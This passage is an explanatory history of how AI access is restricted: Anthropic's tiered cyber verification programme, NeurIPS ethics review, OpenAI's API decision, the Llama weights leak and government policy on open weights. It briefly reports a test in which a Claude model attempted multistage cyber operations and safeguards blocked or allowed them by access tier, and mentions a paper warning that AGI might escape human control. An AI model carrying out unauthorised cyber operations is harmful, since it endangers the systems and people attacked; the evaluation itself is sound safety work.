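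On 6 October Anthropic combined Glasswing with an existing scheme that had let vetted security teams use its weaker models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. By early December the tiers included the newer Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
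| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Responding to attacks, studying malware and confirming flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | Simulated attacks and writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though high demand has caused delays |
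| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls | High-risk tests of those systems | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. People outside the programme can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and look for new ones in source code they own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

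The outlet also reports that Anthropic tested how the tiers differ by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, with five attempts at each. Each challenge required the model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, no attempts were blocked and the model completed 34. Because the test used only multistage operations, it does not measure how often Defense Access interrupts the ordinary defensive work it is meant to allow.

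### Who gets the head start

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objected that the two companies were helping to decide which defenders could use the best tools. Security firms once competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to models. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security firm Aisle, argues that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

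Glasswing's first partners were mostly large technology companies. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* found that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators were less involved, and noted that AI companies choose which defenders get access without the government's classified knowledge of threats. It also acknowledged that the programme could benefit all defenders because so many people use the partners' products. Anthropic gave much the same reason for choosing them. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, a village school can get the fix through an automatic update. But the school may still need help with problems Microsoft will not fix, such as a weak password or a badly configured server.

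Both companies have responded to the charge of favouritism by admitting more people. OpenAI relied on identity checks from the start. Anthropic's October announcement, given in Spanish in NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, lists regional hospitals and municipal utilities among those eligible for Defense Access. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Security companies can also apply to use Claude on behalf of customers, who receive the finished work without using the model themselves. This may suit a small utility better than an account, since access to Mythos is of little use to an organisation with nobody to act on the model's findings.

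Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. For now, Anthropic decides whom to admit and can withdraw access at its discretion.

Wider access does not ensure that defenders use the time well. In an article for Lawfare, the IAPS researchers who proposed differential access complained that neither company had a concrete plan for helping the neediest organisations turn a model into better defences. Anthropic wrote in June that the main difficulty was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Its partners found at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and each one remains a danger until someone fixes it and users install the repair. The company has responded by helping partners write patches with Mythos and paying for more repair work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of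 Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, starting with a few large grants. IAPS thinks the government is better placed than AI companies to solve the practical problems of deploying such tools.

Small defenders also started late. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It opened Defense Access to Mythos models on 6 October. If the forecast was right, a small firm that joined that day had two to eight months to prepare. Glasswing's first partners had started six months earlier.

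Toner warns that even a well-used buffer may be too short. AI could advance so quickly that societies face several new threats at once, or someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Developers could not then regain the lost time by restricting their next model.

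## Publication rules at machine learning conferences, 2019–2022

OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict a model because they hold it, but nobody has the same control over a published method. Most machine learning researchers publish through a few large conferences. From 2020, the organisers of those conferences asked authors to write about the harm their work might do and began to review some papers on ethical grounds.

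### The proposals behind the rules

The GPT-2 dispute was about one laboratory's decision. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) asked what a whole field should do about research on synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound and video that a machine generates or alters. They traced how such research could lead to harm and looked for practices worth copying from other fields with risky research. They recommended regular workshops at major conferences, and institutions to support release practices that would otherwise be burdensome and prone to error. The Grover team had faced that burden the same year, when it vetted each applicant for its largest model by hand.

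The conferences took their main idea from a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues. Hecht's group complained that researchers described the benefits of their work but left out the dangers. Reviewers already decided which papers to accept, and the group wanted them to use that power to make authors discuss the dangers too.

Complaints about published papers gave the organisers a more immediate reason to act. One of the people who ran the 2020 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), among the largest in the field, told Shevlane that the previous year's committee had passed the problem on to be dealt with. Readers had objected to a 2019 paper about generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice, and one AI ethics researcher called the paper transphobic. Others criticised a paper on predicting whether a news photograph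 came from a left-leaning or a right-leaning publication. Shevlane thinks the complaint in both cases was that the paper made questionable assumptions about its subject. OpenAI, by contrast, had worried that GPT-2 worked too well.

### How a paper passed through NeurIPS

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required a broader impact statement, a section on the possible good and bad consequences of the work for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply.

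The NeurIPS organisers gave mixed signals about whether a broader impact statement could lead to a paper's rejection. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely for its statement, while the call for papers warned that NeurIPS might reject a submission for ethical reasons. The two rules are compatible if the statement and the ethics review are separate, but an author reading quickly could easily have thought a frank statement would put the paper at risk.

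The ethics review began when a reviewer, or the area chair overseeing the reviewers, flagged a paper. In 2020 the programme chairs sent a flagged paper to ethics advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. The organisers had found these advisers through senior researchers on fairness and accountability and the ethics teams of AI companies. The chairs considered the advice when deciding whether to accept the paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that it was changed. According to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the conditions in 2020 were to revise the impact statement or to remove a problematic dataset.

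New organisers changed the rules for 2021, after a survey in which authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility.

| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Where authors discussed harm | In a separate statement outside the page limit | Anywhere in the paper, within a limit raised from eight pages to nine |
| What authors had to submit | The statement, or a sentence saying it did not apply | A checklist that included a question on whether they had discussed negative effects on society |
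| Which flagged papers went to ethics review | Those likely to be accepted | All of them |
| Results of ethics review | 13 papers reviewed: 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions | 1 paper rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |

The checklist also covered topics such as reproducibility. Authors could use the extra page for anything, so a discussion of harm now took up space that could have gone to another graph or proof.

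One of the eight papers accepted conditionally in 2021 described a program that identified chess players from their moves. The authors implied that the method could also recognise people by other habits, such as how they write. After two ethics reviews, the programme chairs decided that the paper had not properly addressed the danger of a tool for identifying individuals, and asked for a revision. They accepted the paper after the authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in a harmless setting like chess before somebody builds them for a riskier one. The new section may have made readers more careful, but the method remained just as useful for unmasking anonymous writers.

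The process also depended on technical reviewers to flag the right papers, but the 2021 organisers found that reviewers flagged some unnecessarily and missed others. Late in the review, the organisers searched the submissions for words such as "surveillance" to find more. This kind of search misses a paper on recognising objects in video if its authors don't mention that the work could be used for surveillance.

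Other conferences soon adopted some version of these rules. By 2022 the main conferences on language processing, including ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, asked for some kind of impact statement and ran ethics reviews. CVPR, the large computer vision conference, strongly encouraged authors to discuss ethical and social implications and told reviewers to credit those who did. ICLR encouraged an ethics statement and let reviewers flag papers, and ICML expected authors to point out and address any risks.

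### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS required a separate statement only in 2020, so that year's papers form a self-contained record of how researchers responded. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements had an average length of 169 words and a median of 138, and the shortest was "Not applicable".

Ashurst's group counted 185 statements, or 10%, as opting out. They treated anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the shorter ones individually. Seventy-four were ambiguous, and they classed 45 of those as opt-outs. Different judgments could have put the rate anywhere from 7% to 11%. The rate varied much more by subject, from 2% of papers on applications to a quarter of theory papers. The other three-quarters of theory papers did not opt out, although the organisers had told theorists they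 did not have to write a statement.

The group also counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative", which appeared 4.6 and 3.6 times in an average statement. They call this a crude measure of how much authors discussed benefits and harms, and it is, since an author who mentions a use in hospitals is claiming a benefit without using any word for "positive". Their word counts are more informative about misuse. "Privacy" appeared 403 times and "malicious" 113 times. Even if every use of "malicious" was in a different statement, only 6% of the statements contained it. Some authors will have written "misuse" or "abuse" instead, so the share who discussed deliberate harm was probably higher, but it does not seem to have been a common topic, although it had started the argument over GPT-2.

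Because word counts can't show what authors meant, Nanayakkara and colleagues read statements in random order and sorted passages into themes. They stopped at 300, when new statements added little. The most common impact they found was efficiency, in 90 statements, followed by bias or fairness in 72, robustness and reliability in 64, and privacy in 58. Effects on the media, chiefly the spread of misinformation, appeared in only 18. Many authors treated efficiency as good in itself and did not say who would benefit.

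Some of the statements addressed who gains from publication. In 17, authors wrote that their work would make a technology available to more people, and they nearly always presented this as a benefit. One group, however, warned that a tool for making images more easily would also make harmful fakes easier to produce. Another group argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available, because it only improved on existing capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues later developed this marginal-risk argument more fully, and called for evidence that the group did not provide.

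A survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault helps explain why the statements were short. Most respondents had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half had spent less than one. Some called the task a burden or said they were not qualified for it. Others thought the reflection was valuable, and 16% had asked someone outside their team for help. The organisers were also partly responsible, because their sample statement was only 191 words long.

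Prunkl and colleagues had seen similar difficulties in a British experiment that required nanoscience researchers applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Those who went beyond minor risks had worked with specialists from other disciplines. Prunkl's group, which included Dafoe, also noted that NeurIPS authors described risks after finishing the work. Grant applicants and researchers who need approval for experiments on people do so before they start, when they can still change the plan.

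### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In May 2021 a non-profit organisation that had spent two years consulting researchers on publication norms set out what it thought the field should do. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its purpose, its likely consequences and the computing power it used. They should also make such consequences a normal subject of conversation.
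- Research leaders should review possible consequences early in a project, and praise people who point out bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how seriously authors have engaged with the consequences. They should set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too dangerous to publish.

The suggestion to report computing power is directly relevant to misuse, because readers can use the figure to estimate which attackers could afford to train a similar model. Early review addresses the complaint about timing, because a team that notices a danger in the first month can still choose a safer design.

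The last two recommendations separate two judgments that NeurIPS authors had found easy to confuse. An ordinary reviewer would check whether the authors had thought about harm, much as reviewers check whether authors have read the earlier literature. Only a separate process would consider withholding the paper. Authors could then be candid with the ordinary reviewer at less risk, though still some, because a candid statement might lead the reviewer to refer the paper to the separate process.

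The Partnership also wanted the amount of discussion to match the size of the advance. A paper reporting a small improvement to face recognition could cite an existing account of the dangers, while a paper reporting a breakthrough would need its own. This would reduce boilerplate. But as with marginal risk, small advances can add up, and the white paper recognises that a slight improvement can push a technology into wide use. It would leave such cases to the separate process, though somebody would still have to notice them among thousands of submissions.

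### Why review did not restrict dangerous research

Shevlane's dissertation contains the fullest criticism of the conference rules. Between 2019 and 2021 he conducted 42 interviews with 37 people in universities and companies. He also collected thousands of tweets, and for the conference chapter he read many of the published ethics reviews and took notes on 14 papers. He found many of his interviewees by writing to authors in bulk, and he expects that those who replied cared more than most about risk or publication. The interviews are therefore evidence of the reasons researchers had for their views, but not of how common those views were.

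Shevlane compares the new rules with an attempt at secrecy in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. Szilard and his colleagues arranged to send papers on nuclear fission to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record the date of receipt and delay publication, so that authors could prove they were first without revealing the result. The scheme failed because a French team published the key finding in *Nature*. An AI conference could in principle hold back a dangerous paper too, but Shevlane found that ethics review had developed into something quite different. He blames the peer review system on which the organisers had built it.

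Reviewers judge papers one at a time, but the effects of AI come from many papers together. Fewer than a fifth of the papers at NeurIPS 2019 were classed as applications, and most of the rest made small additions to general methods. A 1986 paper made backpropagation, the procedure for adjusting a neural network's weights in training, widely known. No reviewer at the time could have sensibly listed its social consequences, because its importance became clear only with other techniques and far more computing power. Backpropagation now underlies every use of deep learning.

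Authors who did raise larger dangers could face objections from reviewers. In a paper submitted to ICLR 2022, the authors wrote that their work was relevant to artificial general intelligence (a system with the broad abilities of a person) and that such a system might escape human control. A reviewer said this lacked nuance and asked for the implications of this particular paper. The authors replaced the warning with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact.

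That exchange also shows that authors who want their papers accepted have reason to leave out anything a reviewer might dispute. One academic told Shevlane that people kept to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Others suspected that company lawyers and publicity staff checked industry researchers' statements, because a journalist could turn an honest admission into a headline.

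Rejection on ethical grounds is too harsh a penalty to use often. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and nearly 7,000 on academic grounds. Shevlane thinks researchers would never tolerate a conference that turned away half its papers as risky. An AI safety researcher he interviewed agreed that, roughly speaking, the most dangerous papers are often the best ones, because they add most to what AI can do. A conference that rejected the most dangerous papers would therefore often reject its best ones. Rejection also might not keep the work secret, since authors often post their papers online while they are still under review.

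Finally, researchers rarely know who will use their paper and cannot stop them. They can only add a warning. One paper on reconstructing medical scans warned readers not to use the method on patients until medical professionals had studied it further. Such a warning may well influence a hospital, which wants to avoid accidents, but it will not deter someone who intends harm.

Shevlane argues that these limits pushed reviewers towards problems that authors could fix. When a team submitted brain recordings for training a program to estimate how hard a person is concentrating, the ethics review dealt with data protection, not with how employers or governments might use a headband that measures attention. Reviewers of another paper asked for more detail on the treatment of laboratory monkeys. Both are proper subjects for an ethics review, but neither would help a conference decide whether publication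 favours attackers.

### Reflection as the aim

The 2021 organisers described ethics review at that early stage as "educational, not prohibitive", so they would not have considered this a failure. They sent every flagged paper to ethics review, including papers with no chance of acceptance, because they thought all authors could learn from the comments. On this view, a researcher who has had to think about harm may choose a different project next time. One defender of the impact statement conceded on Twitter that a single paper might be the wrong scale for thinking about harm, but worried that most researchers would never think about it unless some part of the scientific process made them.

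Shevlane does not claim that this approach is ineffective, and says that measuring its influence on the field was beyond the scope of his research. Ashurst and colleagues also think one year with little guidance was too short a trial. Their study and the one by Nanayakkara's group examined what authors wrote, so neither would detect a researcher who quietly dropped a project. The defence is plausible, but nobody has shown that the statements changed what researchers did next.

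The paper on GPT-3, which won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS 2020, supports both sides. Its impact statement, the longest of the year at 4,337 words, covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. If the rule requiring impact statements was meant to encourage reflection, it worked best here. But the conference did nothing to control who could use GPT-3, which OpenAI did by withholding the weights.

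### From papers to models

In May 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich of Stanford University proposed a review process for the models themselves. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* discussed how developers should share large models that can be adapted to many tasks with outside researchers. It suggested a review board drawn from the research community. A researcher would tell the board what she wanted to study and which model, data or code she needed, and the board would advise whether and how the developer should provide it.

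Such a board would avoid two of the difficulties Shevlane found at conferences. It would consider a whole model instead of one small advance, and it could recommend limited access, while a conference can only accept or reject a paper. But developers would have to agree to take part, whereas authors who want the prestige of a NeurIPS paper have to follow the conference's rules.

NeurIPS kept the checklist and later added a question about release. In the 2025 version, authors had to say whether they had discussed their work's effects on society, and whether they had described safeguards for releasing any data or model with a high risk of misuse, such as a language model or an image generator. They could answer no to either question if they gave a reason. The organisers could reject a paper that lacked the checklist without reviewing it.

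## Why AI companies chose APIs

OpenAI published a paper on how it had built GPT-3 but did not release the model for download. In June 2020 it opened its API to a limited group of customers, who could send GPT-3 text and receive a continuation. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld a text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one.

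*Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) reports that companies such as Amazon and Google already sold language software through APIs. Shevlane still considers the GPT-3 API a sharp break from normal practice, because GPT-3 was also leading research, and AI researchers expected to be able to download such models.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

When it launched its API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models instead. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were also so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, whereas a small business could afford to send requests to an API. Finally, OpenAI could not predict how people would use the models, and it wrote that an API felt "inherently safer" than an open release because it could change or withdraw access if a use proved harmful.

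The argument about small businesses explains why OpenAI offered an API, but not why it kept the weights private, since it could have published them and run a service as well. The other two reasons explain why it withheld them. With the weights, a rival could have sold access to the same model more cheaply, and a spammer could have run it without following any rules.

OpenAI's 2024 comment to the US government repeated the reasons about money and misuse for its decision to offer an API, but left out ease of use without saying why. That reason had become weaker by then, because people could rent what they needed to run open models. OpenAI added that hosting its models had since let it detect and cut off state-backed hackers. It also described open weights as a legitimate way to share AI, and noted that it had published the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which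 transcribes speech, though it had not released those of its flagship language models.

OpenAI's founders originally wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, as Elon Musk and Sam Altman told an interviewer in 2015. Asked whether this would help a villain, Altman replied that the many AIs held by other people would probably stop the occasional bad actor. Shevlane does not know why the company changed its position, but he suggests that different people were running it by 2020, and that the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance may have made the founders' view less convincing.

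OpenAI also needed money. It had set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Altman told Vanian that this was necessary to pay the enormous computing bills of large AI projects. Around the same time, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for turning its research into products. In September 2020, three months after the launch, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

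### From internal tool to product

The second chapter of Shevlane's dissertation describes how OpenAI's API began, based on interviews with pseudonymous staff. According to an employee he calls Cameron, it started around January 2020 as a convenience for OpenAI's own researchers. They had already added GPT-2 to the company's chat system as a bot, and had noticed that they learned more about a model when more colleagues played with it. Someone suggested a proper internal service for the larger models, and people soon realised it might be good enough to sell. Cameron mentioned "a slight incentive" to make money, and said a product would also help the relationship with Microsoft.

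Another employee, Robin, saw the API as a way to finish what the company had started with GPT-2. Both accounts could be true, since different people may have wanted the API as a research tool, a product or a barrier to misuse. Shevlane describes the API as a strategy for preventing misuse, but warns that OpenAI's leaders may not have thought of it that way. They may have adopted it mainly for business reasons and gained the protection as a bonus.

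GPT-3 was also easier to sell through an API than earlier models would have been. A company that wanted a language model for one task had usually needed its own copy to train further on examples of that task. With GPT-3, a customer could often type the examples into the request instead. In one case from the GPT-3 paper, the user writes "sea otter" followed by its French translation, then writes "cheese" and leaves the translation blank for the model to fill in. Shevlane uses the word "pliable" for models that people can adapt this easily. A developer loses fewer customers by keeping the weights private when its model is more pliable.

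The model's size had a similar effect. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told Shevlane that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When his group released a model with 2.7 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3's 175 billion, people constantly complained that they couldn't use it.

### The cost of training

Other groups had reproduced GPT-2 within months. OpenAI withheld GPT-3 more successfully, which Shevlane attributes mostly to scale. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and took over 100 times as much computation to train. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open model of that size, and EleutherAI's largest was about a ninth as big.

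As a student, Leahy had trained his own copy of GPT-2, which generally fitted on a single chip. He described the work as plugging the parts together. GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which he thought would take five to ten good engineers. EleutherAI's volunteers could manage the engineering, but they couldn't get enough chips. Google lent them some, but not nearly enough, and by December 2020 they were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered to buy the hardware if EleutherAI would test it. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the deliveries.

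Shevlane calls this barrier a compute moat. If only a few organisations can afford to train a certain kind of model, they have more say over how people use it, and governments have fewer developers to regulate. Researchers at Salesforce, however, argued that a published model's effects depended mostly on the people who used it, since anyone could change it cheaply. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting Google's language model BERT to a question-answering task cost about $3. Robin accepted that adaptation was cheap but thought this was a reason not to publish, because a laboratory that spends millions on a model and then uploads the weights loses its only chance to influence what people do with it.

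Cameron thought the moat around GPT-3 was "tiny" and would last a year at best. Robin worried that an open model of similar ability would undercut OpenAI's rules, particularly among the least scrupulous users. The moat also depended on other wealthy developers keeping their models closed, which they did in this period. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel trained models like GPT-3 and sold access through APIs, while DeepMind, Huawei and others built large models for research and kept them private.

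High training costs help explain why OpenAI could keep GPT-3 to itself, but they do not show its motive. A developer that has spent millions on a model is better able to prevent misuse and also has more reason to charge for access.

### Wider access under the same rules

OpenAI admitted only selected customers to the first version of the API and reviewed each application before launch. According to OpenAI, reviewers asked who would use the product, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. A program that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject was more dangerous than one that kept a person in the loop or limited the length and topic of its answers. Staff sometimes asked a developer for a login and tried the product themselves. Cameron told Shevlane that the company assumed most developers were "well-intentioned but lazy", so it also gave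 them ready-made safety tools, such as a program that flags toxic text.

In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for its API. Developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment at once, though OpenAI still reviewed what they built before it went live. The company also banned some material, including all adult content, because its filters could not reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones. It said that it might relax such rules as the filters improved.

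OpenAI said progress on safeguards allowed it to end the waiting list. This is plausible, because better filters and monitoring reduce the need to choose customers in advance. But the change also brought in more paying customers, so a commercial motive would explain it equally well.

The companies selling API access then tried to set common standards. In June 2022, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) presented a joint statement with Cohere and AI21 Labs for any organisation that develops or deploys large language models. They recommended that providers prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with others who have a stake in the technology. Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs' *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment* (2022) also asked for good working conditions for people who review model outputs. AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language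 models* introduced the statement by saying that the principles came from experience with APIs, but that the companies hoped they would be useful for open releases too.

The statement did not ask anyone to keep weights private, and its recommendations on misuse required little change from companies that already had usage rules. The companies also did not see safety and sales as opposed. A model that follows instructions more reliably is easier both to control and to sell, and after two years of the API, OpenAI reported that basic safety research had made its models considerably more useful commercially.

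### Keeping the methods private as well

An API protects a model's weights, but not the ideas in the paper about the model. The GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's related work on scaling laws, which measure how performance improves with more data, computation and parameters, showed other laboratories that they could make large gains just by building larger models. Leahy told Shevlane that publishing this work was potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. Although he wanted GPT-3's weights to be public, he thought nearly all the damage had come from the paper.

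OpenAI's staff had worried about this too. Cameron said they held back the GPT-3 paper for some months, then tried to make it long and dull, with few examples of the model's writing near the front. OpenAI published no blog post about the paper. The API undid much of this effort. In July 2020 early customers posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working code, and searches for the model's name peaked nearly two months after the paper came out.

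Robin said the company's discussions about whether to publish such papers were hard to settle. Publishing the scaling laws might make the field more scientific and its results more predictable, which could help safety. It might also persuade governments to buy more computing power and race each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, had decided in 2018 to publish less of its research, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress.

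When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the methods private as well. Its technical report gave the model's test results but left out its size, hardware, training computation, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, but did not explain why each missing detail would have been dangerous. Shevlane had accepted some secrecy about methods, but rarely complete secrecy.

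The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Current and former researchers said that approval to publish had become harder to get, and that papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. The newspaper presented these rules mainly as protecting Google's position against competitors. A six-month delay could give defenders time to prepare, but only if the company told them what was coming.

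In the conclusion to his dissertation, Shevlane sketched a future in which companies keep new methods as trade secrets and build them into products, under government regulation, while universities focus on understanding the models through deep access to them. Companies have since adopted much of this secrecy, but outside researchers still lack most of that access.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta tried a middle option between an API and open publication. In May 2022 it announced OPT, a family of language models of up to 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. It published the smaller models and offered the largest to researchers who applied. In February 2023 it announced the first Llama models and again took applications, granting access case by case to academics and people from government, civil society and industry laboratories.

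Approved researchers received the weights themselves, so any of them could pass on the files, a weakness Shevlane had identified in selective disclosure. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the Llama weights on the forum 4chan. Another person publicly proposed that Meta add the link to its official instructions. Meta asked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to remove copies, and later asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a program that downloaded the weights. Both sites complied, but people who already had the files could still share them.

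In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed many commercial uses. The licence prohibited certain uses, but Meta had little means of enforcing those limits. Meta released larger and better models on similar terms up to Llama 4 in April 2025. In April 2026 it replaced Llama in its own chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark.

The leak did not necessarily cause the open releases that followed. Meta earned its money mainly from advertising, so it lost little by giving models away. OpenAI listed some benefits that lead companies to publish weights, including a better reputation, easier recruitment, and outside developers who improve the technology the company uses. But the leak did show that Meta's way of restricting Llama had failed, which made returning to that method less attractive.

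### Safety or money

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights does not show why the company did so, because withholding them helped both to protect sales and to prevent misuse. Decisions in which these two aims conflict are more informative.

Reviewing every application took up staff time at OpenAI and turned away some customers. Robin told Shevlane that, as far as he knew, few companies with APIs supervised their customers so closely. A company that cared only about revenue would have had less reason to do this, though it might still have feared a scandal that would embarrass Microsoft. The restrictions of 2026 are stronger evidence of concern about safety, because Anthropic and OpenAI offered their most capable cybersecurity models only to vetted defenders and so gave up sales to everyone else.

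Other decisions are easier to explain commercially. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI wrote that even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky, and cited its own study, which had found that GPT-4 added no significant risk of someone creating a biological threat. Yet it kept the weights of both GPT-4 and GPT-3 private, even though Meta had reported that a much smaller Llama model beat GPT-3 on most tests. OpenAI may still have worried that people would use GPT-4 for fraud or hacking, but publishing GPT-3 seems to have posed little danger once anyone could download a better model.

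In 2025 OpenAI began to move back towards open weights. In January, Altman admitted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, said that an open model would let OpenAI reach businesses that did not want to use its API. OpenAI published open-weight models that August. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to competition, but a company concerned only with safety might have made the same change, because DeepSeek's releases had reduced the risk that a similar open model would add.

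OpenAI's computing bills and its agreement with Microsoft probably gave it enough commercial reason to keep GPT-3's weights private. Worry about misuse seems to explain its supervision of customers better than commercial interest does. OpenAI had acted on that worry publicly in 2019, before it had a product to protect.

Internal documents from the first half of 2020 could show whether this judgment is right. If staff compared the likely income from an API and from an open release, but considered misuse only after choosing the API, safety was a secondary reason. If they had ruled out an open release as too dangerous before anyone proposed a product, safety was a primary reason. Another test is whether a company publishes the weights of models it no longer sells. Once better open models exist, doing so adds little risk and doesn't reduce sales, so a company that still refuses must have some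 other reason, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding lawsuits over its training data.

### The part played by Oxford

Shevlane's paper on structured access cannot have caused OpenAI to choose an API, because it appeared nineteen months after the launch.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* calls for research into central licensing of access |
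| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers start an API for their own colleagues |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens the API to selected customers |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI ends the waiting list |
| 13 January 2022 | Shevlane publishes *Structured Access* |
| 25 April 2022 | Shevlane joins DeepMind |
| 2 June 2022 | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs publish their joint principles |

Shevlane's paper named an existing practice and proposed ways to extend it. Much of his evidence came from OpenAI's service and the people who ran it, so in this case the company influenced the Oxford work.

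OpenAI explained its choice of an API in its launch post and its 2024 comment, but named no work from Oxford in either. An explicit citation would have been the clearest sign that Oxford had influenced OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI still compared warning defenders before a wide release to responsible disclosure in computer security, an analogy that Shevlane and Dafoe had criticised four years earlier. It agreed with them that some protections would have to come from outside AI, and gave screening DNA orders as an example. But many people in biosecurity had recommended such screening, so OpenAI could have got the idea elsewhere.

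The personal connections are stronger, and some are older than the API. Brundage led the 2018 report, which OpenAI staff also worked on, and then joined OpenAI's policy team. Dafoe commented on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement. So people at OpenAI knew the idea of centrally controlled access at least two years before the company offered it. This makes some influence likely, particularly on the rules for customers, but Cameron's account begins with researchers who wanted a convenient tool. Shevlane and Dafoe both went to work at DeepMind, which could have affected that company's later decisions, but this is not evidence that either man was involved in the publication rules reported in 2025.

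Meta's application process for access to OPT and Llama, the secrecy about GPT-4 and the joint principles of 2022 all resemble what the Oxford researchers proposed, but companies had commercial reasons for each and could have arrived at them independently. Cohere and AI21 Labs had a more obvious example to follow in OpenAI. Both wrote usage rules very similar to OpenAI's, and Shevlane found that many mentions of AI21's name in its own terms of use linked to OpenAI's charter.

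## Model weights in government policy

In 2023, governments began to ask whether a company should be free to publish the weights of any model it had trained. Britain published advice for developers. The United States gathered evidence and later promoted open models. The European Union imposed duties on the developers of the largest models, and China drafted export controls. By December 2026, none of them had banned open-weight models as a class.

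### The case for government oversight

The Centre for the Governance of AI, by then independent of Oxford University, made a detailed case for government oversight in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Elizabeth Seger wrote the paper with more than 20 colleagues, including Garfinkel and Hazell, and thanked Shevlane for his comments. They argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, such as models that could help someone build a biological weapon or disable a power grid. They did not claim that any existing model was that dangerous.

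Part of their argument was about cost. They estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model (about 1.7 million hours of chip time at $1 to $2 an hour). Once Meta had published the weights, anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs only one serious flaw in a power company's software might not have to run the model for long.

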